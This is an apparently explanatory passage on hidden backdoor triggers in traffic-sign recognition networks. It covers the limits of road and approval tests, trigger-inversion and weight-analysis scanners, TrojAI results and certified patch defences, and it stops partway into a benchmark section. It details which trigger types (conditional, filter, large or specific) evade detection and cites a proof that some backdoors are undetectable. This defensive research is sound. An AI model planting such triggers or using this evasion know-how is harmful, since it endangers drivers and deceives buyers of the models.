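An attacker who plants a trigger also trains the network to pass the customer's accuracy test, as in the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues. If 1% of the networks on offer contain a trigger, and 99% of clean networks and 98% of tampered ones pass the test, then 0.99% of the networks that pass still contain a trigger. The test measures how well a network reads ordinary signs, so a pass gives the customer almost no information about whether somebody tampered with the network.

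### Hundreds of millions of miles

Developers of self-driving cars have the same sampling problem with crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far such cars must drive to demonstrate that they are safe. Their formula is the one above in different symbols:

C = 1 − Rⁿ

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

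That is the easy case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the researchers would need to observe about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96, deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Mileage is even less informative about triggers. A test fleet that drives the same roads repeatedly may see only a few thousand different signs in a million readings. The calculation also holds only if the roads stay much the same after the test, but an attacker can put up a sticker the next day.

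*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only the miles driven. Nobody would build an autonomous car without precautions that justify some confidence before the first drive, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. The objection is fair. For triggers, evidence from before the first drive may be worth more than the driving, because a search of the network can test stickers that have never been on any road.

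### What approval tests and safety ratings require

Approval tests for cars on sale use far smaller samples. The European Commission's rules for intelligent speed assistance also limit these tests to signs that are uncovered and have no significant damage, which includes vandalism. The rules would therefore normally exclude a sign with a trigger sticker, whether or not the car read it correctly.

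For the first test, the testing organisation chooses at least three different signs that show a speed limit as a number. It puts them in places that the car's map does not list, so the car cannot rely on stored data. Each sign must be in clear view for at least one second, without fog, heavy rain or blinding sunlight. The car passes if it displays every limit correctly no later than two seconds after driving past the sign. At low speeds, the rule uses a distance instead of a time. The manufacturer provides documents for the remaining numerical signs. Another test uses at least three signs that imply a limit without stating it, or that cancel one.

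The car must also complete a drive of about 400 km on public roads, with at least 15% of the distance in darkness. At least a quarter of the route must be on each of three kinds of road: urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar. The score is

distance with the correct limit ÷ total distance × 100%

and it has to reach 90% overall and 80% on each kind of road. If the car misread one sign and showed the wrong limit for 2 km, it would lose half a percentage point. The requirement applies to signs that meet the same conditions on damage and covering, so the car can apparently pass even if it misreads a vandalised sign along the way.

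More broadly, the rules require manufacturers to design the system to avoid or minimise errors in real driving, to identify challenging situations, and to show how they deal with them. A manufacturer could include stickers in that analysis, but the rules don't specifically require it.

Measuring accuracy by distance can also hide ordinary errors. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports on road tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicles for insurers. Thatcham measured the accuracy of each car over distance and also at each point where the limit changed:

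| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Worst of the three | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The worst car scored above the European threshold of 90% accuracy by distance, although it got about one in four speed-limit changes wrong. Long stretches with an unchanged limit raise accuracy by distance, and a brief error at a change barely lowers it. When a car makes this many ordinary mistakes, drivers and testers have little reason to suspect that a sticker caused another one.

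All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in the United Kingdom, such as 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham wants manufacturers to filter these out. Filtering would be sensible, but it would not help when a sticker produces a believable limit.

Euro NCAP, a voluntary European safety rating, has made its test of speed assistance more demanding. The older test consisted of 60 miles on mixed roads and an evaluation on a track (Autocar, *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*). In 2026 Euro NCAP started to independently verify the accuracy of speed limit information on real roads (European Transport Safety Council, *Euro NCAP*, 2026). The route has to include at least three countries. Testers choose them at random from nine (What Car?, *2026 car safety update*).

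Euro NCAP's draft of the new rules, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), required more than 80% accuracy both by distance and by event. Counting events separately deals with the problem that Thatcham found. Random routes make it harder to tune a car for the test, but they still sample ordinary signs. The table of contents of the July 2026 version, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026), lists sections on speed limit information and speed control but no separate section on altered signs.

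In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drafted its own test in June 2026. The *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) uses a closed track and sets requirements for the system's availability and settings, the speed limit display and the warnings to the driver. It does not list resistance to altered signs as a criterion.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, gives manufacturers a framework for arguing that an AI component is safe, from the choice of training data to monitoring after sale. It does not prescribe a fixed set of signs for every car to read, so whether a manufacturer tests altered signs depends on the risks it identifies and the evidence it chooses to collect.

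Adding altered signs to the official tests would catch some flaws. A test in which a car read 300 signs with randomly chosen stickers would have about a 95% chance of exposing any flaw that affects at least 1% of such stickers. It could reveal, for example, that the network fails whenever a dark block covers part of the sign. But it would almost certainly miss a flaw that only one sticker in a million triggers, and no road test can include enough stickers to change that. Finding such a sticker takes a search guided by the network's scores. Manufacturers can usually obtain these scores, but outside testers of a finished car cannot.

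## Searching a model for a hidden trigger

A company that buys or downloads a sign reader usually has the whole network on its own computers, even if it never sees the training data. It can therefore use the network's scores to search for a trigger, rather than relying on a test set that happens to contain one. Trigger inversion does this by reconstructing the mark an attacker may have planted. Weight analysis uses no pictures and compares the numbers inside the network with those of other networks, some clean and some tampered with.

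### One search for every label

The best-known method of trigger inversion is Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). The defender needs the network and a set of correctly labelled clean pictures. In a network without a planted trigger, a patch that turns every sign into "speed limit 80" has to be large, because it must outweigh the features that make a stop sign look like a stop sign. A planted trigger creates a shortcut, so the label the attacker chose should need an unusually small patch.

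The program starts by treating one label as the suspected target. It describes a patch with two grids the size of the picture. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1. Together they change a picture x as follows:

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

As in RP2, a 0 in the mask keeps the original pixel and a 1 replaces it, but here values in between mix the two. The optimiser then looks for the m and Δ that make this sum as small as possible:

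average over x of J( f(A(x, m, Δ)), y* ) + λ · |m|

The symbols f, J and y* mean the same as in the RP2 formula. The first term is small when the patch makes the network output the suspected label on every picture. |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the patch's area in pixels. An attacker using RP2 decides in advance where the sticker may go, but the defender doesn't know where the trigger belongs, so the program has to find the mask as well as the pattern. It adjusts λ as it runs to make the patch as small as possible while still changing the label of more than 99% of the pictures.

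The program repeats this for each label, which means 43 searches for a network trained on GTSRB. It then checks whether any of the resulting patches is abnormally small. To do this, it takes the median size, measures how far each size is from it, and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD):

anomaly index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the patch sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

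Suppose seven labels need patches of 15, 85, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the smallest patch has an index of 85 ÷ 14.8, or about 5.7. No other label scores above 1.4. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the smallest patch would score only 2.3, because one extreme value inflates the standard deviation but barely changes the median.

Wang, Yao and colleagues say that a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure applies to a single label, not to a whole network. If patch sizes followed a bell curve, an untampered network with 43 labels would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one label that far below the median. None of the untampered networks in their tests crossed the threshold. But in a tampered face recognition network with 1,283 labels, the method flagged the trigger's target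 label and 23 others by mistake, where a bell curve would predict about 29.

### A white square on German signs

For the road sign test, Wang, Yao and colleagues added a 4-by-4-pixel white square to the bottom right corner of 32-by-32-pixel GTSRB pictures. This trigger worked on 97.4% of marked pictures. The network's accuracy on unmarked pictures was 96.5%, compared with 96.8% for a version without the trigger, so an accuracy test on unmarked pictures would not have revealed it.

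Neural Cleanse flagged only the attacker's label, with an index above 3. It reconstructed a patch in the same corner as the real trigger, with a size of 14.7 compared with the trigger's 16. The method also found triangles, checkerboards and a square of randomly coloured pixels.

A reconstructed trigger can help repair the network. The researchers took a tenth of the training pictures, pasted the reconstructed patch onto a fifth of them while keeping the correct labels, and trained the network once on the whole sample. The attack's success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.14%. The same amount of retraining on clean pictures alone lowered the rate only to 95.7%. The repair also reduced accuracy on clean pictures to 92.9%, a considerable loss for a sign reader. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

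The white square was always in the same corner of the picture, so a single mask could match it every time. The experiment did not test triggers that move around the frame and change size, as a sticker on a real sign does when a car approaches.

### Tolerant triggers leave a trail

The search works only if partly correct patterns raise the score of the target label, as in the 100-cell sticker example. According to Reese and colleagues, such patterns often do, because a tampered network's output tends to change slowly around pictures that carry the trigger.

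A tolerant network also has more patterns for the search to find. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested two face recognition networks that another team had backdoored with triggers designed to excite particular neurons strongly. Each planted trigger covered about 3,500 pixels. Neural Cleanse found patches of 311 and 574 pixels that were just as effective, though they looked different and were in different places. The defender therefore doesn't need to find the attacker's exact trigger, because any small pattern in the activation set will expose the backdoor.

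The opposite is also true: *BELT* (2023) reports that triggers that respond only to a near-exact pattern escaped defences that had caught looser ones.

A printed trigger has to work from many views, which probably helps the defender a little. But a trigger that works from many views can still be specific, and therefore hard to find.

### When no single small patch works

Neural Cleanse assumes that one small, fixed patch works on every type of sign. TrojAI's conditional triggers and colour filters violate this assumption.

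If a trigger makes a model misclassify only stop signs as speed limits, no small patch will do the same for all the other signs. The optimiser has to enlarge the patch until it works on them too, so the attacker's label no longer stands out. Searching every pair of true and false labels separately solves this, but it takes 1,806 searches for GTSRB instead of 43. This worked when Wang, Yao and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits with one planted pair.

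Conditions on place and colour should in principle cause less trouble, because the optimiser is free to choose both, but they can still hinder the search. If a trigger works only on the lower left of a sign, and the sign's position varies from picture to picture, no single mask will put the patch in the right place in all of them. If the network responds only to a red patch, the score may hardly change until the pattern is nearly red.

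A filter such as sepia changes each pixel according to its original colour, which a fixed pattern cannot do. It also changes the whole picture, while the size penalty makes the optimiser favour smaller changes.

Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, measured how much this matters. For each type of trigger, they mixed 20 tampered networks with 20 clean ones and ran several detection programs on them. ABS is a trigger inversion method that searches pairs of labels and also looks for neurons that the backdoor seems to control. In its filter setting, it searches for a simple colour change instead of a patch. The table gives the share of the 40 networks that each program judged correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5:

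| Type of trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS | ABS, filter setting | BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on every class | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Patch that works on one class | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| "Nashville" colour filter | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "Toaster" colour filter | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Slight warping of the whole picture | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

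Neural Cleanse was good at finding the type of trigger it was designed for, but its results were close to chance on most other types. ABS has a setting for filter triggers, but even that found one filter and largely missed another. BEAGLE did better because it adapts its search to examples of the attack. It needs about ten triggered pictures for each type of attack, so someone must already have caught that type of attack on another model.

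Larger or more numerous triggers are also harder to detect with this method. On GTSRB, the outlier test missed a white square once it was bigger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture, though a person would notice a sticker of that size more easily. When Wang, Yao and colleagues planted separate triggers for more than eight of the 43 labels, the test failed because small patches were no longer unusual. The search still reconstructed every trigger, so an inspector could have spotted them by looking at the patches. When nine squares in different positions all led to the same label, each search found only one. Three rounds of searching and repairing brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

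### Making the search fast enough

Each label needs its own optimisation, so scanning time grows with the number of labels. The face recognition network with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours to scan. Stopping early saves time but can miss a trigger. In one TrojAI network, the patch for the attacker's label was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm, a method by a TrojAI team, therefore spends most of its time on labels whose patches are small or shrinking quickly, but occasionally returns to the others. Reese and colleagues report that this cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that optimise every label.

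The search is much larger for detectors, because a trigger can affect any of the many boxes a detector proposes. In TrojAI's first round on detectors, teams had ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners would have needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, another TrojAI method, first tries to change all the boxes at once. After a few steps, it continues only with the boxes where confidence in the target label has risen most. It also restricts the patch to polygons, which rules out patterns scattered over the whole picture. A scan took a few hundred seconds.

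ODSCAN also shows that specific triggers are harder to detect. Some of the planted triggers responded only to one particular pattern, and in many of these cases the reconstructed patch worked only 50% to 70% of the time. A computed patch can also fool a detector with no planted trigger more than half the time. Success rate alone therefore could not separate the two kinds of detector, so ODSCAN also had to compare the confidence of individual boxes.

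### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Training a network to respond to a trigger changes its weights, the numbers it uses to calculate its answers. Weight-analysis programs summarise each layer with statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weight. Many also include singular values, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs. A second program then learns from labelled examples which statistics are typical of clean networks and which are typical of tampered ones.

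Comparing individual weights is harder because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can do exactly the same calculation with their weights in different positions. To deal with this, one team sorted the weights in each layer before comparing them.

A simpler test uses only the final layer and needs no labelled examples. If a trigger turns every type of sign into "speed limit 80", a much wider range of features must count as evidence for that label than for any other. Reese and colleagues describe how this produces unusually large positive weights for the label. The test adds up each label's weights and looks for an outlier among the totals, much as Neural Cleanse looks for one among patch sizes. It works for triggers that affect every class, so a trigger that affects only stop signs would probably leave a weaker trace.

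Weight analysis is usually fast and requires no pictures. Its main drawback is that someone has to collect or train many networks similar to the suspect one, half of them with backdoors. Large networks are also harder to judge, because they have more spare weights over which a backdoor can spread. Weight analysis also gives only a probability that the network has a backdoor, whereas trigger inversion produces a patch that the defender can paste onto a stop sign and test.

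### What 19,264 networks showed

TrojAI gave both approaches their largest test. Its test team trained 19,264 networks between 2020 and 2024, about half of them with backdoors. The networks included 6,790 image classifiers and 918 object detectors, and the rest covered language, games and computer security. To help the research teams develop their programs, TrojAI gave them some of the networks and told them which ones had backdoors. NIST then ran the programs on networks the teams had never seen, and each program had to estimate the probability that a network contained a backdoor.

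At first, the main score was cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A program that gives a clean network a 90% probability of a backdoor gets a penalty of −ln(0.1), or 2.3, while one that gives it 99.9% gets 6.9. Always answering 50% scores 0.69, and the early target was half that. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their programs better at telling clean networks from backdoored ones.

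TrojAI therefore switched to AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen tampered network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the best results that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in the image rounds:

| Round | Type of network | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
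|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifier | 0.91 | Not listed |
| August 2020 | Classifier | 0.91 | Not listed |
| December 2020 | Classifier | 0.92 | Not listed |
| February 2021 | Classifier | 0.93 | Not listed |
| August 2022 | Detector | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifier | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Detector | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Trigger inversion kept working even after TrojAI added conditions to the triggers in December 2020, partly because the teams knew what to look for. As Cheng and colleagues point out, TrojAI announced details such as the types of trigger, their range of sizes and their possible locations before each round. A company examining a network from an unknown supplier doesn't have this information.

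Weight analysis did very well in two of the three rounds and poorly in the last. The August 2022 detectors had only two designs and one data set, so the practice networks closely resembled the test networks. In the February 2023 round, which used several data sets and more designs, one weight method scored no more than 0.56, after scoring 0.96 and 0.99 in the two earlier rounds. In a separate test with 250 networks trained on GTSRB, sorting the weights raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. So weight analysis can recognise tampered sign-reading networks if it has enough similar ones to learn from.

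Even a program with an AUC of 0.96 would raise many false alarms outside a competition. If the scores of clean and tampered networks follow bell curves of equal width, the program can catch about 90% of tampered networks while wrongly flagging about 10% of clean ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 networks contain a backdoor. The program would flag 9 of these and 99 clean ones, so only one in 12 flagged networks would have been tampered with. In TrojAI's test sets, where half the networks had backdoors, nine in ten flagged networks would have been tampered with.

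### Which backdoors were harder to find

For the February 2021 round, TrojAI's analysts examined what made some networks harder than others. They trained a decision tree to imitate each of the 14 most successful programs, which came from two teams. This let them estimate how much each property of a network changed the chance of a correct verdict.

The network's design and the background pictures made a difference of less than one percentage point. Networks were harder to judge if they had lower accuracy on pictures carrying the trigger or had needed fewer rounds of training. Accuracy on those pictures probably reflects how often the network gave the attacker's label, in which case less reliable triggers were harder to find. For one of the teams, networks with one trigger were harder to judge than networks with two.

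The share of training pictures that carried the trigger had the largest effect, at 8.4 points on average. The direction of that effect is unclear because Reese and colleagues state that detection became harder as this share rose, but their conclusion lists low shares among the difficult cases. The analysis covered only 288 networks out of about 900 million possible combinations of settings, and some settings varied without control, so it can suggest what to test next but can't establish causes.

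A trigger that works only sometimes would be hard to find because Neural Cleanse enlarges its patch until more than 99% of pictures change label. If the real trigger works 60% of the time, a patch of the same size doesn't reach that threshold, and the optimiser keeps growing it until the label looks normal. The defender could accept a lower success rate, but then more of the weaknesses found in clean networks would also be mistaken for triggers. TrojAI's study of triggers with low success rates used language models, so it provides no direct evidence about stickers.

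### False alarms and natural trojans

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and many came from ordinary errors. If a badly trained network often mistakes 30 km/h signs for 80 km/h signs, a small patch can make it do so every time, and a search for small patches will find it. The test team therefore tried to make its networks as accurate as possible, and the research teams added filters to discard such cases.

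Computed stickers cause an even more basic confusion, because reconstructing a planted trigger and computing a sticker are nearly the same calculation. The optimiser returns a patch for every label, whether or not anyone tampered with the network. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse examined a network that sorts small everyday pictures and produced a patch for the label "airplane" that resembled an actual aeroplane. The paper also shows a reconstructed patch that worked almost perfectly for a class that nobody had poisoned. In other cases, the optimiser misses a planted trigger and settles on a mediocre patch instead.

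Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojan" for a weakness that behaves like a planted trigger but comes from ordinary training. For example, a network may learn to recognise cows partly by grass because most of its pictures of cows include it. McAfee's tape on the 35 mph sign could have exploited another natural trojan, since a small mark reliably produced one particular wrong reading and there is no evidence that anybody had tampered with the camera's software.

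Ex-Ray, a method by one of the TrojAI teams, tries to separate natural trojans from planted ones. Suppose a search has found a patch that makes a network label 30 signs as 80 signs. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest group of neurons that distinguishes the two types of sign. Swapping the activity of these neurons between pictures of a 30 sign and an 80 sign should swap the network's labels. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons that distinguish plain 30 signs from 30 signs with the patch. If the two groups largely overlap, the patch probably just adds the features of an 8, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. If they don't, the patch changes the label through neurons that have little to do with how the signs differ, which suggests it was planted. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

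A more recent method avoids some of these features from the start. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, observed that Neural Cleanse tended to draw the target person's face instead of the trigger when it searched a face recognition network. Their program pushes a picture away from its correct label and records which wrong label appears, rather than pushing it towards each possible label. If stop signs turn into "speed limit 80" unusually often, that pair of labels is suspicious. This requires one search per picture instead of one for every label, so it is much faster for networks with many labels. The program then compares the suspect network with a small one trained on trusted pictures to exclude the parts of the picture that matter for normal recognition.

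Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on digits, faces and GTSRB signs and report that it detected all six kinds of backdoor they tried, including some whose triggers overlap with the object's features. They also use it to find and repair natural weaknesses, so a positive result does not by itself show that someone tampered with the network.

A small mark that makes a model read 35 as 85 is dangerous to a driver whether or not somebody planned it. The difference matters more to a company deciding whether to trust a supplier. The company can repair a natural weakness and keep the supplier, but a planted trigger suggests that the model may contain more of them.

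Natural weaknesses need not involve a patch. TrojAI's analysts examined a clean model that identifies types of site, such as military facilities, in images with a recorded time and place. Its error rate for military facilities differed significantly in images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. The analysts suggested, as future work, testing whether detection programs raise more false alarms on models with stronger weaknesses of this kind.

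### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better search methods will not find every possible backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this under cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

Their first result concerns a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers. An attacker can take any classifier and add a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a valid digital signature, a piece of data that is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. A tester without the key cannot find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even with a great deal of computing power. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security does.

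The second result covers a tester who can see every weight, but it applies only to certain simple models. In one of them, the first layer is made of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker chooses these numbers so that they contain a backdoor but look just like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

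Neither result transfers easily to a sticker on a road sign. The first does not stop a buyer from opening the network and finding the extra components that check signatures. The second does not cover the deep networks that read signs, in which training adjusts every layer. The proofs also assume the attacker can set the exact numbers that enter the model, but ink, sunlight, blur and distance change those numbers in every frame, and one wrong digit makes a signature invalid. Cameras can read exact data from printed codes, so this obstacle is not absolute, but a code needs many clear pixels and a distant sign may be only 15 pixels across.

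The proofs therefore rule out a test that works on every possible model, but they do not show that a search would miss a backdoor like the yellow-square one Gu and colleagues planted.

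## Defences that do not need to know the trigger

A company that cannot rule out a hidden trigger can still try to make it harmless. A certified defence comes with a proof that no sticker within stated limits can change the network's answer for a particular picture. The proof limits the sticker's size but not its pattern, so it holds even if the network responds to only one pattern in 10³⁰. A square of 5 by 5 pixels can hold about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations of colours, which is too many to test, but a defence can calculate how much of the network's evidence such a square can affect.

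### Voting over strips of the picture

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) show the network one narrow vertical strip of the picture at a time and blank out the rest. Each strip produces a vote for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. A sticker can change only the votes of strips that touch it.

Take a sign image 32 pixels wide and strips 4 pixels wide. A strip can start at any of the 32 columns, and one that runs over the right edge continues on the left, so there are 32 votes. A sticker on columns 11 to 15 touches every strip that starts between columns 8 and 15, which makes 8. For a sticker of width m and strips of width s:

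strips touched = m + s − 1 = 5 + 4 − 1 = 8

At worst, all 8 strips switch from the right label to the same wrong one. Each switch cuts the lead by two votes, so a lead of more than 16 is safe. If "stop" beats "speed limit 80" by 25 votes to 7, the worst possible sticker leaves it ahead by 17 to 15. If it starts ahead by 23 to 9, the sticker could make it lose by 17 to 15. A lead of exactly 16 can end in a tie, which is safe only if the tie-breaking rule picks the right label.

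This argument does not depend on the sticker's height, so the guarantee also covers a 5-pixel-wide bar running from top to bottom.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly and for which the proof holds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures in ten classes, Levine and Feizi reached 57.6% certified accuracy against 5-by-5-pixel stickers and 83.8% clean accuracy. Wider strips show the network more of the picture, but a sticker touches more of them. In validation tests, strips 11 pixels wide raised clean accuracy to about 92% and lowered certified accuracy to about 45%.

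The method did much worse on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%. Each picture took about 2.5 seconds to process on a graphics card.

Levine and Feizi did not test road signs, and strips would suit some signs better than others. Most strips of a stop sign contain some red or part of a letter, but a 30 sign and an 80 sign may differ only in the first digit. If that digit is 8 pixels wide, only 11 strips touch it. The other 21 look the same on both signs, so any vote from them that adds to one label's lead reduces the other's. The two leads can therefore add up to at most 22, so they cannot both exceed 16.

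### Covering the picture twice

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, instead show the network nearly the whole picture and try to cover the sticker. They don't know where it is, so they use a set of masks that leaves no gaps. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and a sticker of 5 by 5, 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels are enough, because wherever the sticker is, at least one mask covers it completely. The method then works as follows:

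1. Apply each mask in turn and record the network's label. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that produced a minority label and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the results still agree with the minority label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The guarantee applies to a picture if the network labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations to check, including each mask alone. If somebody adds a sticker to a picture that passes, one of the 36 masks will cover it and the network will give the right label, so the labels from the 36 masks applied singly cannot all agree on a wrong one.

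A wrong minority label cannot pass the second step, because one of the second masks covers the sticker and restores the right label, so the labels no longer all agree. If the wrong label has the majority, the right label is in the minority. The first mask that produced the right label by covering the sticker then passes the second step, because the sticker stays covered whichever second mask is added.

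On ImageNet, with a square sticker covering 2% of the picture, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1%. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below the same network's accuracy without the defence. But it took 672 milliseconds per picture on one graphics card, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels 9 metres in that time. A faster setting with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds but reduced certified accuracy to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some video frames, or on several processors at once.

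### Stickers outside the limits

The defender has to choose the largest sticker to guard against, and the guarantee does not cover larger ones. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) points out that such assumptions about size and placement do not always hold in practice.

Guarding against more kinds of sticker makes the proof harder to obtain. On 500 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% of the pictures against one square covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% against two squares of 1% each. Allowing any rectangle that covers 1% of the picture, instead of only a square, lowered the certified share from 68.2% to 49.8%.

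If a stop sign 36 inches wide fills a 32-pixel crop, a 5-pixel sticker on it is less than 6 inches wide. An area that size would cover a Post-it note or McAfee's piece of tape, but not the RP2 stickers, which were spread over several parts of the sign, or a shadow across half of it.

### Certificates for a tampered network

Neither proof depends on how the network produces its labels, so both also hold for a network with a planted trigger. If a clean stop sign gets 25 of the 32 strip votes, a yellow square 5 pixels wide cannot change the result, even if every strip that touches it votes for the attacker's label. The proofs hold only if nobody has tampered with the software that applies the masks or counts the votes, and if the trigger is a sticker within the limits.

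A customer who calculates certified accuracy on trusted pictures can see which answers no sticker within the limits can change, whatever happened in training. Clean accuracy does not provide this guarantee.

Pictures without a certificate have no such protection, and many triggers fall outside the limits the proofs assume. *BadEncoder* (2021) found PatchGuard, an earlier certified defence, insufficient for classifiers built on a tampered network. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), PatchCleanser certified close to 0% of the triggered pictures studied, because the triggers were large or spread over the picture. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also excludes triggers that are features of the scene rather than small changes to the pixels.

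### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Double masking has difficulty with road signs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues tested it in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), using 2,000 test images from GTSRB and the 36 masks described above. It certified only 1.7% of the images with one normally trained classifier and 4.8% with another. On the first classifier, masks near the edge of the picture caused errors in about 3% of cases, but the four central masks caused errors in 50% to 59% because they hid the digits or symbol. Double masking certified none of the 651 speed limit images with that classifier.

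The researchers then trained both networks on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the new training, because the normally trained networks had not received the simpler random-mask training that PatchCleanser usually uses.

With the defence, the better network labelled 93.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.2% for the normally trained network without it. Ordinary signs are far more common than stickered ones, so a manufacturer would have to accept many more everyday errors in return for the guarantee. When Saxena and colleagues attacked the images with digital stickers computed against the same network without its defence, the defended network labelled 85.7% correctly.

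*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% on ImageNet, a set of general pictures, with a single round of masking, against the 64.9% it lists for the best earlier method. But its proofs show only that enough masks cover the sticker, not that the rule for choosing the final label is safe. If exactly six masks cover the sticker, the rule picks a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. A sticker that let the right label appear a seventh time could therefore make the wrong majority label win. The 75.5% should not count as a guarantee until a proof covers this step.

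| Defence | Pictures | Sticker, share of picture | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5%, with a gap in the proof |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser, normal training | GTSRB | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks | GTSRB | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

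PatchCleanser certifies clean pictures whose true label the tester knows, but a car receives pictures that may already contain a sticker. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a sticker fools the underlying network, double masking can recover the right label but can never certify it. In a test with stickers covering about 0.5% of the picture, MRCert's own method, which uses up to four masks, certified 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures that the underlying network had misread, while a defence based on double masking certified none.

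All of these results are for classifiers. For a detector, it must be clear which kinds of error a proof rules out. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) includes ObjectSeeker, which offers a guarantee against hiding attacks, where the detector is made to miss a real object, and lowers performance on clean pictures by about 1%. That guarantee does not prevent a poster from making the detector report a sign that isn't there. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give a picture several labels at once, but these classifiers do not draw boxes around objects.

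### Adversarial training and the REAP benchmark

Adversarial training offers no proof, but it adds almost nothing to the computing time once the car is on the road. During training, a program repeatedly computes stickers that fool the current network, adds them to the pictures, and keeps the correct labels. In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise

average over pictures of [ max over stickers p of J( f(x with p), y ) ]

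The inner part finds a damaging sticker, and the outer part adjusts the network so that this sticker does less harm. In practice the inner part finds only a fairly damaging sticker, not necessarily the most damaging one, so there is no guarantee.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, tested this on detectors using 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. Earlier digital tests had often pasted a sticker onto a clean drawing of a sign. REAP tilts each sticker to match the sign in the photograph and adjusts its colours to the light:

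displayed sticker = α · P + β

P is the original sticker, and α and β set its contrast and brightness to match the sign. To choose the method, the researchers photographed 44 real signs with and without a printed sticker and compared the digital versions with the photographs.

They assumed that the attacker had full access to the detector and computed one sticker for each type of sign. An attack succeeded if the detector had found the sign without the sticker but then missed or mislabelled it. These are the success rates with signs sorted into 11 types by shape and size, in per cent:

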